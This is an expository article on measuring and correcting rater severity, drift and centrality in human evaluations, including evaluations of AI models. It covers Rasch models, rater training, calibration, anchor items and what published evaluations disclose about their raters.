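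The control tasks also show that these corrections can do little in some languages. The average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.28 for English-Japanese (40 annotators) and 0.23 for English-Chinese (39 annotators). Correlations already ignore differences in severity and spread, so even perfect standardization would not raise them, and most of the disagreement was about which translations were better.

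### When the rater drifts

A single offset corrects a drifting rater only for their average severity over the whole project. Suppose the earlier rater, who becomes 2 points more lenient each week on a 0–100 scale, scores 100 outputs a week for six weeks. After the correction, the scores are still 5 points too low in week 1 and 5 points too high in week 6, so a new model scored in week 6 still has an unearned 10-point advantage over a model scored in week 1.

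The same problem appears on a smaller scale in the interviewing agent's scores. In the batch of 1 June, the gap between Zhang and Esposito's two reviewers was 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 overall. B scored about half of that batch, so correcting B's scores by 0.79 makes the batch look about 0.13 standard deviations better than it would on A's scale, which is a quarter of the agent's estimated improvement from March to August. Because the gap had no trend, such errors affect single batches more than the overall direction.

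Giving each rater a separate offset for each week or batch removes most of the drift, but each offset is then estimated from fewer scores. The table continues the example of the rater who gives 600 scores in six weeks. It assumes that the outputs are a random mix and that scores within a week have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Drift per week | Typical error with one offset | Typical error with six weekly offsets |
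|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 points | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |

Weekly offsets are worthwhile for the fast drift, but for the slow drift they add more noise than they remove.

Weekly offsets can also remove real differences between models. If the rater scores only the old model in week 1 and only the new one in week 6, the offsets absorb the whole improvement. Per-rater offsets have the same effect when each model has its own rater. Every week therefore needs outputs from both models, or anchor items.

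When WMT's organizers calculated z-scores for each batch instead of each annotator, two translations that an annotator had scored the same could get different z-scores because the rest of their batches differed. Knowles and Lo compared each annotator's raw scores with that annotator's batch-level z-scores and found that the rank correlation was usually above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76. Where the correlation was lowest, the correction had substantially reordered the annotator's judgments. Some of that reordering may have properly corrected for drift, but we can't tell how much from batches of 100 segments with different systems in them.

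A compromise is to let the offset change over time but pull each week's estimate towards its neighbours, more strongly when the week has few scores. Zhang and Esposito smoothed their estimates of the agent's quality this way. The last batch had only 35 recordings and no critical failures, and the firm's summary reported the rate as zero. But at the previous batch's smoothed rate of 2.5 per cent, 35 recordings would contain no failures about four times in ten. The same smoothing can track a rater's severity without treating every lucky or unlucky week as a change of standard.

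## Many-facet Rasch models, with fixed and changing severity

Least-squares offsets treat a severe rater as someone who takes the same number of points off every output. This can't be right near the ends of a scale, and it assumes that all points are worth the same. The many-facet Rasch model avoids both problems by describing odds instead of points. For each pair of neighbouring scores, it sets

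log(chance of the higher score ÷ chance of the lower score) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold

The facets are outputs, criteria and raters. A criterion's difficulty is high when outputs rarely do well on it. Each step of the scale has a threshold, which is high when raters are reluctant to take that step. All of these are measured in logits, which are natural logarithms of odds.

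Suppose an output has a quality of 1, and the criterion difficulty and the threshold between two adjacent scores are both 0. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds of giving the higher score rather than the lower are 1, so the odds are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0 and the odds are 1 to 1. When choosing between these two scores, the lenient rater gives the higher one 73 per cent of the time and the severe rater 50 per cent.

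One logit of severity always divides the odds by 2.7, but its effect in points depends on the output. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 5 with thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3.

| Quality of the output | Severity 0 | Severity 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.2 |

Software finds the values that best fit the observed scores, even when some raters haven't scored every output. It can also convert the estimated quality back into a fair average, the score expected from a rater of average severity.

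The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Eckes, applies the model to essays from a German language test with 18 raters. Raters 10 and 14 seemed equally strict because their raw averages were 3.48 and 3.45 on a scale from 2 to 5. But Rater 10 had scored weaker essays, and after the model adjusted for this, Rater 10's fair average was 3.94 and Rater 14's was 3.15. The two most severe raters scored one examinee's essay. Its raw average of 4.33 rounded to level 4, but its fair average of 4.84 rounded to level 5. The correction changed the level of 53 examinees, or 17.3 per cent, although raw and fair averages correlated at 0.96.

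### Thresholds and centrality

When all raters share the same thresholds, the model corrects for severity but not for centrality. One remedy is to give each rater their own thresholds. Jin and Eckes (2022) explain in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments* that a central rater's thresholds lie far apart, because that rater gives middle scores to outputs of very different quality. The standard deviation of a rater's thresholds can therefore be used to measure centrality.

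Suppose one rater has the thresholds in the example above, and a central rater has thresholds of −6, −2, 2 and 6. An output with a quality of 4 gets an average of 4.7 from the first rater and 4.0 from the central one. An output with a quality of −4 gets an average of 1.3 from the first rater and 2.0 from the central one. The gap between the two outputs is therefore 3.4 points for the first rater but only 2 for the central one.

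Estimating separate thresholds for each rater requires many scores per rater, since a seven-point scale has six thresholds. Jin and Eckes use a model with fewer parameters, in which all raters share one set of thresholds that is multiplied by a weight for each rater. The central rater in the example has a weight of 2. In an earlier study by the same researchers, adding rater weights changed examinees' ranks by an average of about five places in writing and three in speaking.

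### Fit statistics

The model predicts an average and a variance for every score, so an evaluator can check whether a rater is as consistent as it assumes. There are two common statistics:

outfit = average of (score − expected score)² ÷ predicted variance

infit = Σ (score − expected score)² ÷ Σ predicted variance

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. Values above 1 mean the rater's scores are noisier than the model predicts, and values below 1 mean they vary less. Outfit reacts more strongly to a few very surprising scores. Suppose a rater gives a 2 to an output with a quality of 3, when the model in the first table expects 4.4. If the rater's other 49 scores are typical for outputs with a quality of 0, that single score raises outfit from 1 to about 1.29 and infit to about 1.22.

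The Council of Europe chapter gives 0.5 to 1.5 as the usual acceptable range for infit and outfit, with 0.7 to 1.3 as a stricter alternative. By the stricter limits, two of the 18 essay raters were too erratic or borderline, including Rater 15, who had an infit of 1.39 and an outfit of 1.43. A rater who scores cautiously, lets one impression influence the scores on every criterion, or copies a colleague may have values well below 1.

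A low infit is a poor test of centrality, however. Jin and Eckes recount an example of a rater who gives the same middling score on ten criteria of very different difficulty. The model predicts that those scores will vary widely, so this rater's infit is above 1, while an accurate rater's is near 0. The correlation between the expected scores and the errors is a better test. It is negative for central raters because they score good work lower than expected and bad work higher. In simulations, this correlation and the spread of the thresholds both identified central raters more reliably than infit did.

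Fit statistics also can't show that a whole pool of raters has become less consistent. The model estimates quality from the same scores, so if every rater becomes noisier, the quality estimates move closer together and the average fit stays near 1.

### Linkage

Linkage means that the sets of outputs scored by different raters overlap enough to place all raters on one scale. Because the model estimates a separate quality for each output, scoring different outputs from the same chatbot does not link two raters unless the evaluator assumes that their outputs were equally good on average.

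Raters can be linked with little overlap. In one of the Council of Europe chapter's designs, four raters score ten examinees. Each of the first nine has a single rater, and all four raters score the tenth. This links all the raters with 13 pairings of rater and examinee, instead of the 40 in a fully crossed design. But the link is weak, because every comparison between raters depends on one person's work. If two raters each score that person once, and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated difference between the raters' offsets has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

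A rating design can also split raters into unconnected groups without anyone noticing. Suppose Raters 1 and 2 score the same outputs, and Raters 3 and 4 share a different set. Every output has two scores, but nothing connects the two pairs of raters. For the German essays, the organizers had Rater 6 rescore two random essays from each of the other 17 raters. Without those 34 essays, the remaining raters would have split into three unconnected groups.

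### OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the model to recheck a comparison by OpenAI, which had trained language models to write summaries that people preferred. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 "policies", or ways of producing a summary. Some were models trained on human feedback, and others had learned by imitating written summaries or had no such training. The baselines were human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article. The data contained 6,312 ratings across 639 articles.

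The raters used the scale quite differently. Most gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Raters 4, 10 and 12 gave fewer, and the model estimated that they were mostly severe. It estimated that Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient. Rater 10 also had widely spread thresholds for many policies, a sign of centrality. The paper says at one point that central raters have closely spaced thresholds, but its measure correctly treats a wide spread as centrality. In the 371 cases where at least two people had scored the same summary, agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

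Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish ranked the policies in three ways. The partial credit model in the table is a related model with no terms for raters.

| Analysis | Leading models, best first |
|---|---|
| Raw averages | T5, news-trained model, larger human-feedback model |
| Partial credit model | T5, larger human-feedback model, news-trained model |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Both human-feedback models, T5, news-trained model |

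T5, which ranked first on raw scores, had 11 billion parameters. The two human-feedback models that overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries had 6.7 and 1.3 billion, and were trained on summaries of online posts rather than news. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking was misleading, noting that the larger human-feedback model's raters were severe and that one of them, Rater 10, also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale.

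The new ranking is much less secure than this conclusion suggests. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each policy, so the fits don't share a zero point. If each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, a policy with severe raters will still look worse than it is, which is the bias the correction should remove. Each fit also had to estimate a severity and six thresholds for each rater from little data, about 22 ratings on average.

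A joint model would put all the policies on one scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried one with policy as a facet but could not estimate it. A likely reason is that each summary belongs to only one policy, so raising a policy's term and lowering the quality of all its summaries leaves the predictions unchanged. A possible solution is to leave out the policy term, fit all the summaries together with one severity per rater, and average the estimated qualities for each policy.

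There is also reason to doubt that severity caused the change in order. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater would lower every policy's average by a similar amount, which is unlikely to change their order. The change from raw scores to logits may matter more. In the first table's example, one logit separates a 3.0 from a 3.5 and also a 4.7 from a 4.9. An average in logits therefore gives more credit for nearly perfect summaries than a raw average does, and these raters gave many 7s. The partial credit model makes the same change of scale without correcting for raters, and it had already moved the larger human-feedback model up a place.

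Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept and recommend a larger sample with more criteria. They didn't test whether the gaps between the leading policies were larger than chance would produce. Their reanalysis shows that which policy ranks first can depend on the statistical model, but it doesn't establish that the human-feedback policies were the best.

### Letting severity change

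The simplest way to allow for drift is to treat one person as two raters, for example before and after retraining. This works when the evaluator knows when the change happened. A more general model adds a shared term for each period:

log-odds = quality − rater severity − period term − threshold

The period term shows how the pool's average severity changed but not which raters changed. Another model gives each rater a separate severity for each period. It can track individuals, but it treats a rater's severity in one period as unrelated to their severity in the period before, so each estimate uses only a small part of the data.

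Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, links the periods:

severity in this period = severity in the last period + random change

Each rater has their own typical size of change in severity between periods. A rater's estimates for neighbouring periods stay close together when this size is small and can jump when it is large. This is the same compromise as smoothing weekly offsets, except that the model estimates how much to smooth for each rater. Raters also have their own thresholds.

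Uto tested the link on simulated scores for 100 to 500 essays, with five or ten raters and three or five periods. About 60 per cent of the raters were mostly stable, and the rest tended to drift strongly. The table gives the typical error in standard deviations of essay quality.

| Raters per essay | Error in severity, unlinked periods | Error in severity, linked periods | Error in quality, unlinked periods | Error in quality, linked periods |
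|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.244 | 0.165 | 0.329 | 0.322 |
| Three | 0.336 | 0.247 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| Two | 0.401 | 0.277 | 0.569 | 0.552 |

Linking the periods reduced the error in estimates of severity by about 26 to 32 per cent, but the error in estimates of essay quality by only 2 to 3 per cent. The quality of a single essay is uncertain mainly because few people scored it, and better estimates of severity don't change that. The gain could be larger when scores are averaged over hundreds of a chatbot's outputs, because noise nearly cancels but an error in one week's severity affects every output scored that week. Uto generated the scores from the same model he was testing, so gains with real raters may be smaller.

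The model also needs a prior assumption about how much raters drift. When few raters scored each essay, assuming very little drift smoothed out real changes, and assuming a lot of drift made stable raters look erratic. Uto recommends a value in between, which also fit his real data best.

Those data came from 134 essays by Japanese students. Ten raters scored all of them from 1 to 5 over four days, each in a different random order. Five more raters were told to score in a biased way, and three of these were told to change their severity from day to day. The table shows their estimated severities next to those of the ordinary rater who drifted most.

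| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to become more severe | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Told to become more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Told to alternate | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary rater | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |

The model recovered all three instructed patterns, which is good evidence that it can detect large drift. Six of the ten ordinary raters barely changed over the four days. This fits poorly with the large drift in the two-year classroom study, but four days is a short time, and scoring an essay is a simpler task than observing a lesson.

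The model identified centrality less clearly. One of the instructed raters was told to use mainly the scores 2, 3 and 4. Uto reports that the fitted probabilities showed this habit, but six of the ten ordinary raters had more widely spread thresholds than this rater and may also have avoided extreme scores. An evaluator who looked only at threshold spread would not have picked out the rater who was given the instruction.

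Giving each rater separate thresholds nevertheless improved the model more than linking the days did. Uto compared the models using WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new scores. Lower values are better. For the ten ordinary raters, linking the days lowered WAIC by 18 points, while separate thresholds lowered it by 127. Over a few days, an evaluator may therefore gain more from modelling how raters use the scale than how their severity changes.

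### Practice and the previous item

The October 2026 *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* describes two ways raters can change without becoming steadily more severe or lenient. How severely a rater scores an item can depend on the quality of the item just before it, and raters' ability to tell good items from bad can rise or fall as they work. The model has no term for a gradual drift in severity, so it complements Uto's model.

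The paper applies the model to 100 people who each smelled ten odours and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. The raters became better at telling the odours apart. Their discrimination parameter, which multiplies the differences in the log-odds, rose from 0.86 for the first odour to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05. An evaluator might therefore give new raters some practice items and discard those scores.

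The evidence that the previous odour influenced ratings is weak. Some people had large estimated effects, but even for them the margin of error included zero, which is unsurprising with only ten odours per person. Adding terms for both kinds of change lowered WAIC by 14 points, while changing a technical assumption about how the odours' qualities are distributed moved it by 10 to 22, so the terms for change did little for prediction here. Adding terms for how each person reacts to each odour and how each odour does on each question lowered WAIC by about 1,500. Personal taste seems to have mattered far more than order, though smells may be an extreme case.

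The practice curve is also an average across all raters, so the model can't yet show which individuals are getting tired. According to the paper, estimating a separate curve for each rater would take many more items.

### People and language models on one scale

The same model can compare human and automated raters if both use a common scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted separate models to human and automated ratings of summaries. The results can show how the two groups' rankings of the summaries compare, but not which group is more severe, because each model has its own zero point.

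Sachdeva and Boudol solved this problem in their August 2026 study of hate speech. They first estimated the hatefulness of online comments and the difficulty of ten questions from human ratings alone, then fixed those values and estimated only the language models' severities and thresholds. The comparison used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings.

In this setting, severity means reluctance to call a comment hateful. All nine language models were less severe than the median person. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

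A single severity value for each model didn't fit the ratings well. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The language models were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech" but generally less likely than expected to label a comment as dehumanizing or as calling for violence or genocide. Correcting only for overall severity would leave these differences in the scores.

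Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by nearly half. Developers should therefore remeasure an automated judge's severity after changing its prompt.

### What the zero point depends on

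Neither the basic equation nor this model can show whether a pool of raters is too severe as a whole, so software usually sets the average severity to zero. Fair averages therefore adjust ratings only to the pool's own average severity. The Council of Europe chapter suggests using benchmark ratings when there is reason to think the whole group has been too harsh or lenient.

A model with a free severity parameter for every rater and period also can't separate shared drift from a change in the outputs if nothing connects the periods. Linking each rater's periods, as Uto does, gives an answer only by assuming that the rater's severity probably stayed close to its earlier value.

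Anchor items provide a real connection between rating periods. The essays did this in Uto's experiment, because some raters scored a given essay on the first day and others scored it on the last. People evaluating AI can include anchor items in every round, or fix the values of outputs whose quality is already known, as Sachdeva and Boudol did with comments.

Testing organizations sometimes use stable raters as the connection instead. Thomas O'Neill's *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time* (1999) describes a test with ten raters, four of whom had known severities from earlier rounds. If one of the four changes in severity relative to the others, the organization can treat that person as a new rater and rely on the remaining three. But if raters A and C both become more lenient relative to B and D by the same amount, the new scores fit either A and C having become more lenient or B and D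 having become more severe. O'Neill suggests consulting the raters' histories and trusting those who have been most stable, but this doesn't help if the severity of all four changes by the same amount in the same direction.

### What adjustment can't repair

Stable differences in severity do little harm once the model has removed them. In a 1999 exchange, Lumley and Congdon discussed a test with 50 raters whose severities ranged from −2 to +2 logits. Congdon thought this spread could even be an advantage, because examinees of equal ability would face different parts of the scale. He added the condition that each rater must be consistent across time and examinees. Linacre, who also replied, was more concerned about the raters whose infit was close to 1.5.

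Like simpler corrections, the model can't remove a rater's inconsistency. It can show that a rater's scores fit poorly, but the evaluator then has to discard those scores, give them less weight or collect more. For this reason, the Council of Europe chapter endorses the view that training should aim to make each rater consistent and leave stable differences in severity to the statistics.

### Does adjustment make scores more valid?

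An adjusted score is more valid if it better measures what it is meant to measure. *Examining the Impacts of Rater Effects in Performance Assessments* (Wind, 2018) found that severity, centrality and poor fit all had substantial effects on estimates of students' achievement and on decisions about them. This shows that rater effects can distort results, but only comparison with an outside measure can show whether the adjusted results are closer to the truth.

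In one such comparison, *Examining Rater Effects on the Classroom Assessment Scoring System* (Styck, Sandilos and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the scores that 13 observers gave 77 teachers for their interactions with children. Earlier research had found only weak relations between such scores and children's outcomes, and differences in the observers' severity were a possible reason. The 13 observers did differ significantly in severity in all three areas they scored, but adjusting for these differences did not improve the relations between the scores and the children's outcomes.

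Even a perfect adjustment might have made little visible difference. Suppose severity accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in the scores and is unrelated to the outcomes. Removing it multiplies a correlation by 1 ÷ √0.9, which raises a weak correlation of 0.20 to only 0.21, a change too small to detect in a study of 77 teachers. The weak relations may also be due mostly to other causes, such as noise in the scores or a scale that misses what helps children. The result is therefore poor evidence that adjustment is useless, but it is some evidence that severity was not the main reason for the weak relations.

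*Evaluating the Impact of Rater Effects on Behavior Rating Scale* (2022), a study of teachers' ratings of their students, similarly reports that rater effects hardly changed how well the ratings predicted state achievement test scores, but could lead to "starkly different conclusions" about individual students. The German essays show how both can be true. Their raw and fair averages correlated at 0.96, but placed one examinee in six at different levels.

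In AI evaluation, how much adjustment helps should depend on the decision being made. Adjustment may barely change how well scores predict users' satisfaction across thousands of outputs, but it may still change whether one answer passes a quality threshold or which of two close models wins. Developers could test the benefit by fitting the Rasch model to half of the raters and checking whether its fair averages predict the other half's scores better than raw averages do. Better prediction would show that the adjustment had removed individual raters' habits, but the test would not detect a bias shared by both halves.

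## Choosing, training and assigning raters

Statistical correction can't remove a rater's inconsistency, so developers have to limit it before and during scoring. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this the first line of defence against rater error, though they note that a good scoring system is expensive to design and run.

Raters need training in how to score the particular test as well as knowledge of the subject, as the testing organization ETS points out. A qualification test can show whether they have learned how to score. Ricker-Pedley (2011) had 45 raters score a test set of 75 essays and then another 100 essays as ordinary work. Raters who were more accurate on the test were also more accurate afterwards, and longer tests were more reliable.

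Too many weak raters pass short tests. Suppose the pass mark is 70 per cent agreement with expert scores, and a rater matches the experts on only 60 per cent of outputs in the long run. That rater will pass a ten-output test 38 per cent of the time, but a 75-output test only about 4 per cent. Any test of agreement with experts can also reject people who have good reasons to disagree, so it is worth asking candidates to explain their most unusual scores before rejecting them.

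### Frame-of-reference training

Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981, teaches raters a shared standard for each score. A typical session has five steps:

1. The trainer explains each criterion and shows examples of work at different levels.
2. Raters score a practice output on their own.
3. They compare their scores and explain their reasons.
4. The trainer gives the score that experts agreed on and explains why the output deserves it.
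5. The raters repeat the exercise with new outputs.

One rater might give a chatbot answer with one wrong date a 2 for accuracy, while another gives it a 4. The trainer explains that the agreed score is 3 because the date is wrong but the advice doesn't depend on it. The raters can then apply that rule to other answers, which they couldn't do if they had only learned that they were one point off.

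Two meta-analyses found that the training makes ratings more accurate. They measured its effect as *d*, the difference in average accuracy between trained and untrained raters divided by the standard deviation. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) gives *d* as 0.83 for Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review and 0.50 for *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012). If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80 per cent of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69 per cent by the second. The second estimate is probably more reliable because it draws on more than four times as many studies.

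Roch and colleagues also found that training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in the correlation between a rater's scores and expert scores. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this correlation, so trained raters may rank outputs better but still be too severe or too lenient.

Practice seems to improve raters' accuracy more than explanation does. *Rater training*, an experiment that separated the parts of frame-of-reference training, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and that feedback on those ratings improved it further. Instruction about standards made raters agree more but did not make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. If training time is short, a developer should probably use most of it for practice with feedback. Higher agreement after training is weak evidence that the training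 worked, since raters can all learn the same mistake.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that warning raters about leniency, halo and centrality reduces these patterns but can also make ratings less accurate. A rater who has learned to distrust high scores may lower some that the work deserves. In their own experiment with 85 students, the group that received this training together with three other kinds came closest to experts' ratings of how well an employee performed assigned tasks. The same training didn't improve students' ratings of how the employee supported colleagues and the organization, though it did improve such ratings in a second study with 42 employees. The student groups had only 15 to 19 people each, so these differences are uncertain.

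AI developers often work with raters they never meet, but remote training need not be worse than training in person. Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers studied essay raters in *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online* and found that online training was considerably faster than face-to-face training, with no clear difference in rating quality.

### Labels that describe behaviour

Behaviourally anchored scales describe what work at each level looks like. Instead of "4 = good", a scale for medical answers might have "4 = correct advice, but leaves out a minor precaution". To build such a scale, developers collect examples of good and bad work and sort them by criterion. A second group of experts sorts the examples again, and the developers keep those that most of them place under the same criterion. Experts then rate how good each remaining example is, and the examples that get similar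 ratings from different experts become the labels.

The evidence for these scales is mixed. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues explain that researchers turned to training because they no longer expected better scales to make ratings more accurate. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search-dog handlers, found that a list of described benchmarks was not enough for at least some raters and recommends adding training. In Garg and Johari's trial on an online labour market, more specific labels clearly reduced inflated ratings. These results are compatible because labels can stop raters from giving everyone the top score without helping them judge which work is better.

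Example outputs can show what a short label leaves unclear. *Teaching raters to see*, a guide to training assessors in the health professions, includes comparisons of adjacent levels of performance. Raters can see where the boundary between a 3 and a 4 lies by comparing answers that deserve those scores, but not by comparing a terrible answer with an excellent one. Developers should keep the same examples when models improve, unless they intend to change the standard.

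### Calibration rounds and feedback

In a calibration round, raters again score outputs that have agreed scores before they continue with ordinary work. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) studied 46 experienced raters who each scored up to 630 essays from an American graduate admissions test. Calibrating on the first day affected their scoring for at least three days of work. Experienced raters may therefore not need to calibrate every day, but the study provides little evidence about new raters.

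It is less clear whether feedback during scoring prevents drift. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and gave the results to "table leaders", who interpreted them for the raters. The raters drifted towards the mean, but the planned comparison with a control condition failed. Hoskens and Wilson believed the cause was contamination at the level of the table leaders. The study therefore can't show whether the feedback worked. A better test would give the two conditions separate leaders.

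Frequent feedback can make a stable rater worse. Suppose a rater has exactly the right standard, but the average of 25 scores a day varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the rater corrects each day for the previous day's full deviation, their offset, which was zero, will vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. Correcting for half of each deviation still creates an offset with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Supervisors can avoid most of this overcorrection by waiting to give feedback until a rater crosses the limits of a control chart. They should also discuss particular outputs, because a rater who is told "you are 3 points too low" may add 3 points to everything.

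Feedback can also encourage raters to copy each other. If three raters score independently, each with noise of 1 point, their average has noise of about 0.6 points. If two of them copy the third, they agree perfectly, but the average has the full noise of 1 point. Raters should submit their scores before they see anyone else's. After feedback, a supervisor can check whether raters have learned the standard by testing them on new outputs with hidden expert scores. If they have only learned to conform, their scores will move closer to each other but not to the expert scores.

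### A plan for three models, six raters and four weeks

Suppose a developer wants to compare three models and has six raters, each of whom can give 120 scores a week for four weeks on a scale from 0 to 100. Together, they can give 2,880 scores.

The developer first saves each model's answers to 768 prompts and divides the prompts randomly among the raters and weeks. Each week, a rater scores all three models' answers to 32 of these prompts, for 96 scores. The rater also scores the answers to four prompts that a colleague is scoring that week, which adds 12 scores. The last 12 scores are for anchor items, which are the same for every rater every week. These include four answers from each model and range from poor to excellent.

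| Element | What it protects against | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater scores every model equally often | A severe or lenient rater counting more for one model | None |
| Random order | Drift, fatigue or the previous answer affecting one model more | None |
| Hidden model names | Expectations about a model or its developer | None |
| Second scores for 96 prompts | Mistaking one rater's noise or opinion for quality | 10% (288 scores) |
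| Weekly anchor items | Unnoticed changes in raters' standards | 10% (288 scores) |

The other 80 per cent of the budget, or 2,304 scores, goes to the first score of each answer. The random order should keep the three answers to a prompt apart, so that raters don't score them as a set.

Removing the models' names may not be enough to hide them, because an answer can mention its developer or have a recognizable style. Whoever runs the evaluation can delete such mentions and, after the rating is finished, ask raters to guess which model wrote some of the answers. If there are three models and raters guess right much more often than one time in three, the models weren't well hidden.

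The second scores and anchor items make the comparison slightly less precise. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of 0.77 points. Using the whole budget for new answers would reduce it to 0.68. Equal shares and random order already prevent most drift from favouring one model, so a developer who only needs to rank these three models could leave out the anchor items, but would need them to compare the scores with next month's or to check whether a model has reached a fixed standard.

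With twelve anchor items, the developer can detect much smaller shifts in the whole pool than in one rater. If repeated scores have noise of 10 points, the smallest change between two weeks that the developer could reliably detect would be about 3 points for the pool and 8 for one rater.

The number of second scores to collect depends on their purpose. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* gives one hypothetical example in which a random 5 per cent of responses get a second score as a quality check, and another in which every response in a field test gets two scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend about three to five raters per output. That makes sense when each output's score matters, such as when it will become training data. For comparing models' average scores, rating new outputs usually adds more information than rating the same ones again.

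Six raters may still be too few, however many answers they score. Suppose raters' preferences for model A over model B have a standard deviation of 4 points. With six raters, these differences contribute a standard error of 1.6 points, twice as much as the choice of answers. The total standard error is 1.8 points. Twelve raters who each do half as much work would reduce it to 1.4. But if each rater needs 60 practice outputs, training would take 720 scores instead of 360, on top of the budget.

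### An experiment on order and length

*The Effect of Observation Length and Presentation Order* (Mashburn, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) tested whether it matters how raters watch recorded lessons. The study used 141 forty-minute lessons, three from each of 47 teachers, and randomly assigned eight trained raters to four conditions, two per condition. The table shows the reliability of the teachers' scores in three areas, where 1 is perfect.

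| How raters watched | Emotional support | Instructional support | Classroom organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lesson | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Two 20-minute halves, in sequence | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Two 20-minute halves, in random order | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Four 10-minute parts, in sequence | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Random halves had the highest reliability in all three areas, but the gains over the other conditions were not statistically significant. Ten minutes may be too short to see a complete exchange between a teacher and students.

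There is better evidence that raters' impressions carried over from one half of a lesson to the next. The correlations between the two halves' scores in the three areas were 0.76, 0.64 and 0.74 when raters watched the halves in sequence, but 0.47, 0.40 and 0.48 when they watched them in random order. The lessons were the same, so real similarity between the halves can't explain the difference. Seen alone, the higher correlations could be mistaken for a sign of careful scoring.

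The two raters who watched halves in sequence also became more severe on emotional and instructional support over time. The scores of the two who watched in random order were much more similar at the beginning and end. But each condition had its own pair of raters, so one pair may have been more prone to drift or to let first impressions last. Mashburn and colleagues could have reduced this problem by having every rater work in every condition.

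Even if random order didn't reduce drift, it spread the drift more evenly across the teachers. In every condition of the experiment, adding lessons reduced error more than adding raters did, which supports spending money on more material.

### What published evaluations disclose

Many published evaluations don't give enough detail to judge their raters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 language-technology papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long AI-written texts. Of these papers, 77 per cent gave the number of raters, and the median was three. Only 22 per cent described steps to ensure quality, such as training or a pilot study. About half of the papers with more than one rater reported how well the raters agreed. The median paper covered 7 of the 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for, even though they counted a detail as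 covered if the paper gave any information about it.

A broader audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave the number of annotated items for 86 per cent of tasks, but described training for only 18.7 per cent and released the guidelines for 34.1 per cent. Papers that evaluated models disclosed less than papers that built datasets. Some researchers may have trained their raters without reporting it.

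Even a short description of the raters can help readers judge the ratings. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students judged whether language models' answers were correct, without knowing the topic of the study. Together they gave 10,800 labels, each working for about six hours, or one label every six seconds per student. That may be enough time to check a short answer against a key, but not to assess a long argument. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) describes two doctoral students and an experienced researcher who evaluated 40 AI-written literature surveys on seven measures. Their assignments overlapped and their average agreement was above 0.80, but all three could still have been too lenient.

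Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own study as a minimum template. It describes the annotators' backgrounds, training and agreement but omits that they then worked on separate batches of papers, so a reader can't tell that differences between annotators could have affected the results. It also gives agreement on multiple-choice questions as 0.25 to 0.3, while the methods section gives 0.46 and 0.52.

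To judge a set of numeric scores, a reader needs to know:

- how many raters took part, who they were, and how many outputs from each model each of them scored;
- how the evaluators assigned and ordered the outputs, and whether raters knew which model wrote them;
- the exact wording of the scale, the training, and any pass mark;
- how many outputs had more than one rater, and how far apart their scores were;
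- when the scoring took place, and how scores for any anchor items changed;
- which raters or scores the evaluators removed, and how they corrected the rest.

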